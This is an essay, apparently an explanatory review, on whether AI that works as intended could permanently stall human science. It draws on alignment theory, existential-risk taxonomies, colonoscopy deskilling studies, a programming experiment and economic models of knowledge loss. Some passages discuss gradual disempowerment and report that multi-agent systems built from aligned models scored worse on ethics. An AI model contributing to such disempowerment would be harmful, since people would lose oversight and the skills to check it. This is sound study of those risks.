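# Could an aligned AI permanently stall human scientific progress, and would that count as a catastrophe?

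## What would stall, and what counts as an existential catastrophe

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that most discussion of catastrophe from AI concerns people who misuse these systems or systems that turn against people. Another possibility is that the systems work as intended, and people hand them more and more of science until human scientific progress stops for good. Whether this could happen, and whether it would belong in the same class of disasters as human extinction, depends a good deal on what exactly stops.

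An AI system might correctly answer every research question people put to it. In the first decade, thousands of scientists would read its answers and be able to explain them. But checking the answers would be slow and never turn up a mistake, and students would have other things to do, so each decade fewer people could say why the newest vaccine works. People would still take it, sensibly, and it would protect them. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) start from a similar oracle that never gives its reasons. They object that nobody in such a world could explain the vaccine, or carry on if the oracle went away.

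### Three ways for science to stall

New results arrive faster than ever in that world, so in one sense its science has plainly not stalled. The word covers three different outcomes:

- *A halt of all discovery*: neither humans nor machines add to scientific knowledge any more. For example, a world government has its AI systems block all further research, and the ban holds for ever.
- *A halt of human understanding*: machines go on discovering, but what humans can explain and contest no longer grows. For example, an AI designs a new cancer drug every month, and no chemist alive can account for any of them.
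- *A halt of human discovery*: humans may still understand new results, but no longer find them. For example, physicists spend whole careers mastering the textbooks that an AI writes about its own experiments.

In the oracle's world, human understanding is gradually coming to a halt. Most human discovery would end too, because people who cannot follow the existing results are badly placed to add to them. Some discovery could continue, since people do stumble on things that work. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of its mechanism, and Heidari and Mohseni point out that they still use lithium that way. But people could stop making discoveries and still understand science very well.

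"Human understanding" here means understanding held by a community. No physicist understands all of physics, so Heidari and Mohseni require only that understanding be spread among people who can pass it on. They look for the ability to explain a claim, the ability to challenge it and reject it if necessary, and the skills to keep working without depending on a particular AI system. They think over-reliance on AI most easily erodes the last two. This seems right, because a person can still follow a good explanation long after losing the ability to spot a bad one.

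Philosophers disagree about whether science would halt if human understanding stopped growing. If scientific progress is the accumulation of knowledge, every correct result counts and the oracle's world is progressing well. Heidari and Mohseni side with the philosopher Dellsén, who holds that progress is increased understanding. They therefore distinguish a verified finding, which somebody has checked is correct, from an understood finding, which people can also explain, defend and contest. They count a finding that is merely verified as potential progress. No experiment will settle this disagreement, because it is about what science is for, but keeping the three halts apart lets us describe a world without settling it first.

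### What "aligned" means

The AI in this scenario did everything people asked, but it is less clear whether it did what they *wanted*. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things an AI could align with: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her objective interests, and moral values.

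For stalled science the important line runs through the middle of that list. An AI aligned with *present requests* gives people what they now ask for, sensibly interpreted. An AI aligned with *considered interests* gives them what they would want after informed reflection, or what is in fact good for them. (Moral values can go beyond both, since the right act is sometimes in the interest of nobody who is giving the instructions.)

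Suppose a chemistry student asks an AI to analyse her data the night before a deadline. An AI aligned with present requests supplies the analysis, while one aligned with considered interests has to take into account whether she is trying to become a chemist. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude should attend to people's final goals and long-term flourishing as well as their immediate desires. It says reliance on Claude is acceptable when it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may well not want a lesson in writing it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve.

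This is hard to fault as a rule for one person, but it permits a great deal of ignorance, because nearly everyone can, on reflection, endorse leaving most things unlearned.

Aligning an AI with present requests has a further weakness, because requests adapt to circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity and little hope may come to want less. Children who grow up with the oracle may not miss explanations they never had. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) calls the general problem "performative target shift", in which an AI's actions change the preferences by which people later judge it. An AI could satisfy people's current requests throughout a century in which they gradually stopped asking for explanations.

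### Could an aligned AI cause a catastrophe at all?

A quick argument holds that the question is confused. If people would hate to see human science end, an aligned AI would not end it, so an AI that did end it was not aligned. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contains a version of this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which there means a system powerful enough to dominate all of humanity. In that version, an AGI whose final goals match human goals will not disempower humanity, because doing so would conflict with those goals.

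The same paper contains a partial answer. A fully aligned AGI pursues the goals that the relevant humans actually have, which may be malicious or merely thoughtless. A generation could stop learning chemistry through thoughtlessness alone.

Großmann objects to the argument's last step, which infers from a bad outcome that the system was misaligned. If every unintended harm proves misalignment after the fact, then "misaligned" is just a label for whatever went wrong, and no observation could show that an aligned system had done harm. He proposes fixing the standard in advance, as courts do in negligence cases when they judge an act by what was knowable at the time. His example is an AI that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of 2000, the AI did well. But if Transformers later contributed to some disaster,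 a purely backward-looking test would classify the AI as having been misaligned all along.

Progress could also stall without any single goal going wrong. Suppose ten thousand students each get exactly the help from an AI that they would endorse on reflection. Each gives up a skill she can live without because other people have it, and a generation later nobody has it, though no one chose that outcome. Each student's learning had also benefited people outside the conversation (economists call this an externality), but nobody's request included that benefit.

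Großmann writes that "alignment does not compose", meaning that a guarantee about each system does not carry over to the society that uses them all. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same argument about economies, cultures and states. They argue that people could irreversibly lose their influence without any AI system plotting to take it, because machines become the more competitive choice in one role after another. They call that outcome an existential catastrophe and hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent it. One mechanism they describe bears directly on science, because once people expect a machine to take over a task, they and their employers have less reason to invest in the human skill, which can dwindle before the machine is ready.

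Experimental evidence that individually aligned agents can produce bad collective outcomes is still limited. Großmann cites work by Shen and colleagues, who compared single agents with multi-agent organisations, all built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations met business goals better but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that neither this study nor the others he collects establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The case of the students requires only a benefit to people outside the exchange, so it does not depend on these experiments.

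A defender of the objection can reply with a stronger sense of "aligned". An AI that served the considered interests of everyone, including people not yet born, would foresee the combined effect of all those small choices and warn people about it. This is a fair reply, because such an AI would do better than one that handles each request separately. But it would need an accurate forecast of how a whole society changes, which Großmann thinks is practically infeasible in open environments. It would also need a way to weigh the interests of today's students against those of their grandchildren, which Gabriel leaves as an open problem for any account based on interests.

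Even unanimous agreement would not close the gap. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Everyone could agree on a future that seemed the best of all when they chose it but turned out to be a terrible waste. These replies apply to every AI except one defined as never contributing to a bad outcome. The objection is true of that AI, but it doesn't help predict what any actual system would do.

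### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom's paper is also the source of what Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers probably the most-cited definition of the term: either Earth-originating intelligent life dies out prematurely, or something permanently and drastically destroys its potential for desirable development. The destruction must be both permanent and drastic, and Bostrom calls even a delay of several million years before humanity makes good use of its resources "brief". If science stalled for five centuries and then recovered, the stall could lead to a great many deaths without being an existential catastrophe.

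He sorts the possibilities by their relation to *technological maturity*, which means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

| Class | What happens | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity | |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse |
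| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Unconsummated, ephemeral |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good | |

The classes that matter most for stalled science are permanent stagnation and flawed realisation.

In an *unrecovered collapse*, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. Bostrom thinks this needs a special explanation, since survivors would ordinarily rebuild. Perhaps the collapse destroys a resource that rebuilding requires, or somebody makes an irreversible discovery of a means of destruction so easy that tiny groups can bring down any civilisation. *Plateauing* means that progress flattens out, possibly somewhat above today's level but far below technological maturity. In 2013,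 Bostrom thought rapid technological change made this look less imminent, but he allows that a stable global regime could block new technology and use surveillance and neurochemical manipulation to stay in power. *Recurrent collapse* is an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, and it is the hardest of the three to bring about. Its cause must bring down global civilisation without killing everyone, and must do so again each time people rebuild, whatever they have learned.

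Bostrom adds that the longer the period, the less likely humanity is to remain on a plateau or in a cycle, and that it eventually moves above or below that pattern. So anyone who claims that a stall would be permanent needs to explain what would keep it from ending.

A halt of all discovery below technological maturity is plateauing, more or less by definition. (A halt at maturity is not stagnation, because there would be little left to find that could make anyone much more capable.) A halt of human understanding alone is different because by "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life rather than our species. He also notes that a civilisation of superintelligent machines able to invent the remaining technologies quickly would already count as mature. If the oracle is that capable, its world is not stagnating in his sense, however little its people understand. But if the oracle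 broke and nobody could rebuild it or do without it, the halt of human understanding could lead to an unrecovered collapse.

Short of that, the loss of human science could only count as a flawed realisation. Bostrom calls a future *irremediably* flawed if nobody can feasibly put it right, and *dismally* flawed if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realised. In an *unconsummated* realisation, humanity develops mature technology but fails to put it to good use. Bostrom's example is an immensely wealthy civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody enjoys the wealth, but he also mentions vast numbers of very happy minds in a future that lacks some other crucial ingredient. An *ephemeral* realisation starts well but cannot last, for example because rival factions wear it down through war or use up its resources in a race to colonise space.

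Someone who believes that the end of human science would be an existential catastrophe, even if machines discovered everything, will most naturally say that human inquiry is one of those crucial ingredients. The word "dismally" then requires that the future lose most of what it could have been worth, not just that it be worse than a future with human scientists.

Bostrom defines permanent stagnation by purely descriptive criteria, so people who disagree about whether humanity has plateaued can in principle find out by looking at what humanity is able to do. Calling a future a flawed realisation requires a value judgement. Two people could agree on every fact about the oracle's world and still disagree about whether it is dismally flawed, because one values understanding for its own sake and the other cares almost entirely about health, company and long life. Some such judgements are easy,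 since hardly anyone would defend a future in which a small population scrapes by in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers lie unused.

For harder cases, Bostrom suggests that someone who is unsure whether a change would be bad, but sure that it would not be good, has reason to prefer that it not happen. This suggestion is of little help with an AI that cures diseases, because nobody can be sure that such a change would not be good.

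In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He means to include successors to *Homo sapiens*, and Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes passages that show this. Greaves calls his definition and Bostrom's essentially equivalent, but Ord classifies catastrophes differently, by the kind of future that gets locked in: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives but has little or no value.

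He then divides the dystopias by who wants them. A topic page at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives his terms: *undesired* if nobody living there wants the dystopia, *enforced* if some do, and *desired* if most or all do. The desired dystopia is the most relevant to an aligned AI, because people could ask for such a world, get it and be content with it even if it had lost most of its value.

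Another question is how permanent a stall must be to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves considers a world dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of ever falling. Good futures are still possible under it, but she argues that the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe because it shifts so much probability from much better futures to much worse ones. The same issue arises for science. As long as books survive, people could in principle relearn everything, but the probability that they ever would is what matters.

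Any case of stalled science therefore raises four questions:

1. What stops: all discovery, human understanding, or discovery by humans?
2. For whom does it stop: one profession, one country, or everyone, including the generations to come?
3. Can people reverse it, and how likely are they to do so?
4. How much value goes with it, measured against what the future could otherwise have held?

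## Skill loss among doctors and learning programmers who use AI

No experiment can last long enough to test for a permanent stall, but researchers can measure how people's skills change during their first hours or months with an AI that works as intended. They have looked for two kinds of harm. In *deskilling*, people lose a skill by leaving the task to a machine. In a *failure to form skill*, learners never acquire the skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it to them. A surgeon who is out of practice and a student who never learned to operate might perform equally badly, but the surgeon will probably recover with practice, whereas the student needs someone to teach her.

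### Experienced doctors in Poland

The evidence on deskilling comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) and removes the ones she finds. Because missed adenomas are hard to count, hospitals track each doctor's *adenoma detection rate*, the proportion of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. AI detectors mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination, and in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials they raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

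Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, investigated how doctors who regularly used an AI detector performed without it. Four Polish centres had introduced one at the end of 2021 as part of a larger trial, in which the date of the examination determined whether the detector was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues first compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from roughly the three months before the detector arrived and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after its arrival to give the doctors time to get used to it. The comparison covered 1,443 colonoscopies, 795 before and 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

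Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations. Afterwards the rate was 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69). If the AI caused the fall, the doctors missed an adenoma in roughly one patient in 17 that they would have found a few months earlier. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

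Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the detector and paid less attention without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when they used an AI.

The fall has other possible explanations. Every doctor in the later period had used the AI, so no comparison group worked through the same winter without it. Poland had also suspended its national screening programme from January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Counting those done with AI, they performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period against 795 in the first. The doctors may therefore have been more rushed, and the patients may have had different complaints. Budzyń and colleagues raise this problem, and say they could adjust for patients' ages but had no record of how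 long each doctor spent looking, which would have helped to show whether doctors were rushing. They also concede that the two centres with the best initial rates saw the largest falls, as one would expect if those autumn rates had been high by chance.

The results from examinations that used AI make these worries harder to dismiss. With the detector on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% that doctors had found unaided before AI was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI was making up for part of the skill doctors had lost, and that earlier trials may have overstated its benefit by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. This is possible, but both rates would also be lower, and AI would still look somewhat helpful, if the second group of patients had fewer adenomas.

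*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the alternative explanations. It found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine.

The published letters about the study focus more on what the fall means than on its statistics. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result and call it "skill reallocation". Doctors who can count on an AI to spot polyps may practise spotting them less and put the effort into something else, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent or wrong, so they recommend regular practice with the AI off. The advice seems sensible, but they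 go too far when they say the study shows that reallocation is already happening. That would require evidence that the doctors got better at something, and Budzyń and colleagues measured no such gain.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who may learn to look for the AI's markings instead of polyps. In a single reply to all the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that trainees should be studied, described their own work as "hypothesis-generating", and asked for proper trials to find out whether the effect is real.

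### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have since run something closer to such a trial at three Norwegian clinics (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because Norway's national registry already collects that figure.

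For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before they used the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first, so Pedersen and colleagues found neither deskilling nor a lasting benefit.

This is evidence against the Polish result but does not refute it. Many of the extra polyps that AI detectors find are very small, and the Norwegian measure would not show whether a doctor had become careless about those. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, who are more comparable to the Polish ones, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12. A modest loss is therefore still possible, though probably not one as large as the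 Polish estimate of 0.69.

The timing also differed. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. However, they did not test their doctors without AI during the middle phase, so we don't know whether the doctors had lost any skill to begin with. To show recovery, a study would have to measure a decline in a group of doctors and then follow the same doctors until they improved.

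The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even when the AI was off, and weaker ones stayed about the same. The study team included developers of the AI system, which the editorial mentions as a possible source of bias.

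Finding more adenomas may not make a colonoscopy better, however. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that doctors in the Japanese data found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI but only 0.7% of those with it. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answer that these percentages come from only 31 and 16 cancers, which averaged about two centimetres across. A doctor should be able to see a cancer that size without AI, so they attribute the difference to the patients. They add that studies of deskilling have varied too much in period, population and method to support a definite conclusion.

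One colonoscopy study, of doctors in Poland, found a loss of skill, but two later studies did not, and there are plausible explanations for the loss other than AI. Even if the loss was real, it looks more like a lapse of attention than a loss of knowledge. The doctors had not forgotten what an adenoma looks like, and their colleagues could presumably have reminded them to look more carefully.

Spotting polyps is also an unusual skill to use as a basis for generalising about science, because it requires staying alert through a stream of similar images, which people do badly anyway. A chemist who lets an AI propose all her hypotheses might lose the ability to form them faster than a doctor loses the ability to search, or she might not lose it at all, and we can't tell which from polyp detection rates.

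### Programmers who were learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had not yet learned to use Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. All of them used Python, a common programming language, at least once a week. Most had at least seven years' coding experience, so they were beginners only at using Trio.

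Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other retrieved records and handled any that were missing. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

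The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which the paper reports as a 17% gap. The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for an effect on learning, and would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster on average, and some of its members spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. The AI did help people finish, since four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second program and nobody with it did.

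The largest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program fails. Shen and Tamkin plausibly attribute this to people without the AI getting more practice with errors. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some errors, such as a warning that the program had set up an operation and never waited for it to run, could only be fixed by someone who understood Trio, so working through them taught people about it.

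Failing to learn how to write Trio code probably does little harm if an AI can write it, just as most programmers cannot write machine code. Shen and Tamkin deliberately left code-writing questions out of the quiz. Failing to learn debugging is more of a concern, because debugging is how a person finds out that the AI has made a mistake. Being able to debug the AI's code is similar to being able to challenge a claim and not just follow it, which Heidari and Mohseni require.

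The average also hides large differences between people who used the AI in different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 participants into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
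| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people in the last row did almost the same thing as those in the first, except that they also asked the assistant about code that already worked. They took about four and a half minutes longer and scored more than twice as well. The exact numbers are unreliable because one of these groups has only two people. The participants also chose their own habits, so those who asked good questions may have been the ones who wanted to learn. Still, the pattern makes it unlikely that AI help in itself prevents learning. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found that doctors who had trained with an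 AI detector later did better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who had trained conventionally. That study was also small, with only six doctors.

Whether the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment was aligned depends on what "aligned" means. It gave participants what they asked for, which is all that alignment with their present requests requires. But some of them said afterwards that they had been "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. An AI that served their considered interests might have occasionally asked them questions. They may not have welcomed this, though, because the experimenters had told everyone to finish as fast as possible, as employers often tell their workers.

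People also find it hard to do without AI. In an early pilot of the experiment, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin warned the next set of participants more explicitly, but about a quarter of them still used it. The researchers eventually had to switch recruitment platforms and check the screen recordings.

Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports a related effect in a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better with AI help, but when they then had to work alone, they did worse and were more likely to give up than people who had not had that help. Liu suggests this is because AI teaches people to expect an immediate answer. The trials cannot show whether this carries over to longer tasks, but if it does, it would be worse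 for science than ignorance of any particular programming library, because researchers can easily work on a problem for a year without getting any results.

These two studies are more informative than ordinary classroom data because they used random assignment. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes classroom data in which students scored much higher on assignments for which AI was available than on supervised exams without it. The paper does not attribute the gap to AI, because exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes.

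Shen and Tamkin's participants worked for about an hour on a task their jobs did not require, and took the quiz straight afterwards. The researchers say that skills form over months or years. Someone who learned little about Trio during the study could learn it the following week, perhaps after a program broke. But GPT-4o responded only when participants asked it something, and Shen and Tamkin expect that AI agents that do the whole task would leave even less for the learner to do.

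Learning a library is also very different from choosing a problem worth ten years of work. A physicist could plausibly leave all her programming to an AI and remain as good a theorist as ever. But perhaps people acquire scientific judgement largely by doing the dull parts of research next to someone who already has it. If so, an AI that takes over only the dull parts could do a lot of damage by keeping new scientists from developing that judgement.

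### When novices stop working beside experts

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) builds an economic model of this second possibility. The model concerns *tacit knowledge*, which is know-how that people learn by doing and never fully write down. For example, an investment banker can write a manual on the steps of a valuation, but can't fully write down how to sense that a number looks wrong. Ide cites evidence that people pick up tacit knowledge from those they work with. At one large company, young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

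In the model, everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Experts differ in skill. To produce anything, an expert needs a fixed amount of routine work done for her. Machines can do only some of it, so novices do the rest. A novice who works for an expert picks up the expert's tacit knowledge and becomes exactly as skilled.

If each expert needs two novices and there are as many novices as experts, only half of the experts can find enough help to produce, and competition ensures that these are the better half. Each of them trains two successors. The next generation therefore consists of two copies of the better half of the last one, so the average expert has improved even though no one has invented anything.

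If machines take over some of the routine work, so that each expert needs only 1.5 novices, output rises at once. The machines do the work better than the novices did, and the displaced novices can work for experts who previously had none. But those experts had none because they are mediocre. The next generation therefore learns from the top two thirds of experts instead of the top half, as does every generation after that.

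Ide derives a simple formula for the long-run result. If *N* is the total amount of routine work per expert and *I* is the part that machines do, then output grows in each generation by a factor of

(*N* − *I*)^θ

where *N* − *I* is the number of novices per expert and θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how common extremely skilled experts are. With the values that Ide uses for his charts, automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately jumps by about 68%, but growth per generation falls from about 30% to just under 10%. By the third generation, the economy is producing slightly less than it would have done without the new machines, and the gap keeps widening. These values are illustrations, not estimates of any real economy.

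If each expert takes on one novice, growth stops because good and bad experts leave one successor each. If experts take on fewer than one novice each on average, some novices find no expert to work for and learn nothing. Ide does not follow that case very far, but if each expert trained half a successor on average, the number of people with the skill would halve every generation. After ten generations, about a thousandth of the original number would be left.

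If the concern is permanence, a failure to form skills is more worrying than a loss of existing ones. If every experienced doctor in the world became worse at colonoscopy next year, they could practise, and the best of them could retrain the others. But if no new doctor learned colonoscopy for forty years, the people who could have taught it would have retired or died. The loss would have to be worldwide to be permanent, because otherwise a country that had stopped training its own doctors could send students to one that had not.

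Everyone in Ide's model is careful and plans ahead. A novice would pay a great deal to learn from a top expert, because the knowledge will make her rich later, but she has no savings and no bank will lend against know-how that it can't verify or repossess. All she can offer is her work, for little or no pay. When a machine does that work better, she has nothing left to offer in return for training. The expert who buys the machine makes a sound decision for herself but ignores most of the harm to the next generation, much as the students in the earlier example gave up skills that other people would later need.

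The conclusion could reverse if AI saves an expert enough time to run three projects instead of one. She may then work with more novices than before, even though each project needs fewer, so her skills spread faster and growth rises. Technologies that create new work for novices have the same effect. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the displacement of novices better. He cites one study in which firms that adopted it reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, with no change for senior staff, and another that found a 16% relative decline in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. But he also cites studies with mixed or opposite results, and acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked whom the displaced juniors end up learning from, which is what his argument is about.

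The model should be applied to science with care. In its basic version, progress consists of spreading the best existing practice, so it is better suited to explaining how a laboratory's know-how survives than how anyone makes a discovery. It also assumes that production always needs a human expert. Under that assumption, people have a reason to maintain training, because an economy with worse experts eventually grows more slowly. If AI could supply the expert's judgement as well, human expertise could die out while output kept rising, and no firm would lose money as a result. In science, human discovery, and probably human understanding, would then halt while machines made discoveries rapidly.

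An AI that good might also be able to teach, however. Ide's novices can learn only from human experts, but the programmers who questioned the assistant about its code seem to have learned a fair amount from it. If an AI could teach a good chemist's judgement as well as the facts of chemistry, a missing generation would be much less of a disaster, because the next would still have a teacher. People have also sometimes rebuilt lost know-how from written records. The recovery of human science would then depend mainly on whether enough people wanted to spend ten years learning to do something the AI already did better.

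## A model in which accurate AI advice wears away shared knowledge

In Ide's model, novices learn from the experts they work for, but people also learn from strangers through textbooks, journals and web forums. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how AI could deplete this shared knowledge while giving everyone good advice.

The model assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor has to know how infections work and what is wrong with her patient. She works hard on a difficult case for the patient's sake, but she also learns a little that would help other doctors, and some of it reaches them. If an AI tells her what is wrong with the patient, she can skip the work, and the other doctors lose what she would have passed on. She has no reason to consider that loss, because it falls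 on them. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a learning externality.

### The two equations

In each period of the model, a new group of people make one decision each. Each person estimates two quantities, one that is the same for everybody and one that is peculiar to her own case. An estimate succeeds if it lands within one unit of the truth. Getting her own case right is worth nothing unless she also gets the general part right. The main quantities are:

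- *X*, the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate the common quantity (precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a higher *X* means smaller errors)
- *e*, the effort a person puts into learning about her own case
- τ_A, the accuracy of the AI's advice about that case, which is also a precision
- *I*, the size of the group that pools what its members learn
- α, the cost exponent. Effort costs e^α/α, and the closer α is to 1, the more sharply people change their effort when its payoff changes.

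The other symbols are constants. Δ_X is the extra value of getting both parts right. λ_I is how much a person learns about her own case from a unit of effort, and λ_G is how much that effort adds to general knowledge. σ⁻² is how precisely she knows her own case before she does anything. Σ² is how much the common quantity shifts between periods, for example because new diseases appear.

A person raises her effort until a little more would cost as much as it is worth:

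Δ_X · G(X) · λ_I · g(σ⁻² + λ_I·e + τ_A) = e^(α−1)

Here G(τ) = 2Φ(√τ) − 1 is the probability that an estimate with precision τ succeeds, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its derivative, g, is the rate at which precision raises that probability. The left side of the equation is the benefit of a little more effort. It grows with *X*, because understanding one's own case helps more often when the general part is right. It shrinks as τ_A rises, because someone who already has an accurate answer gains little by improving it.

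Everyone's effort then feeds into the next period's general knowledge:

X_next = [Σ² + (X + λ_G·I·e)⁻¹]⁻¹

People add λ_G·I·e to the stock, and then the world changes and makes some of what they knew out of date.

Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the constants, so a worked example can only show how the equations behave. Let α = 2 and Σ² = 0.1, set the other constants to 1, and start with a stock of general knowledge *X* = 0.5. Without AI (τ_A = 0), the first equation gives an effort of about 0.113. This raises *X* to 0.613, and changes in the world then reduce it to about 0.58, which is still higher than at the start. With an AI of accuracy 4, effort is only about 0.008, too little to offset the changes, and *X* falls to about 0.48.

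If we repeat the step many times, *X* settles at about 1.15 without AI and about 0.23 with it. So at α = 2, accurate AI leaves people with about a fifth of the general knowledge they would otherwise have had. That knowledge would recover if people gave up the AI, because without AI any stock above zero grows back to about 1.15.

Suppose the AI arrives when knowledge is at its full level of 1.15. Before then, people got both parts right about 51% of the time. In the first period with AI, this rises to 70% because nearly everyone now gets her own case right. It then falls as general knowledge goes out of date, dropping below 51% after about thirteen periods and ending at 36%. But nobody in any of those periods would have done better by refusing the advice. The AI is aligned with each user's present requests, and arguably with her considered interests too, since the harm falls on people who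 come later.

### When knowledge collapses entirely

General knowledge can vanish in the baseline model only if people cut their effort very sharply when its payoff falls. The elasticity of effort, 1/(α−1), is the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%, so it is 1 when α = 2. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that general knowledge can collapse to zero if the elasticity is above 4.

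The threshold of 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to offset changes in the world with the effort people actually make when *X* is tiny. The effort needed is proportional to *X*². The payoff to effort is proportional to √*X*, so the effort people make is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that power is above 2, so as *X* shrinks, the effort people make falls faster than the effort needed, and a small stock dwindles to nothing.

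A larger stock may still sustain itself, in which case there is a tipping point between the two outcomes. For example, let α = 1.2, which makes the elasticity 5, and let *I* be 10,000, with the other constants as before. (With *I* = 1, knowledge would collapse even without AI.)

| AI accuracy (τ_A) | Tipping point for *X* | Where *X* settles if it starts above the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0014 | 5.7 |
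| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.35 |
| 1 | None | 0, from any start |

As AI advice becomes more accurate, the level at which shared knowledge can hold steady falls, and the level below which it collapses rises. The two meet at an accuracy of about 0.55, and above that, knowledge always collapses. Just below that accuracy, knowledge can still settle at about 0.6, but slightly more accurate AI takes it to zero in the long run.

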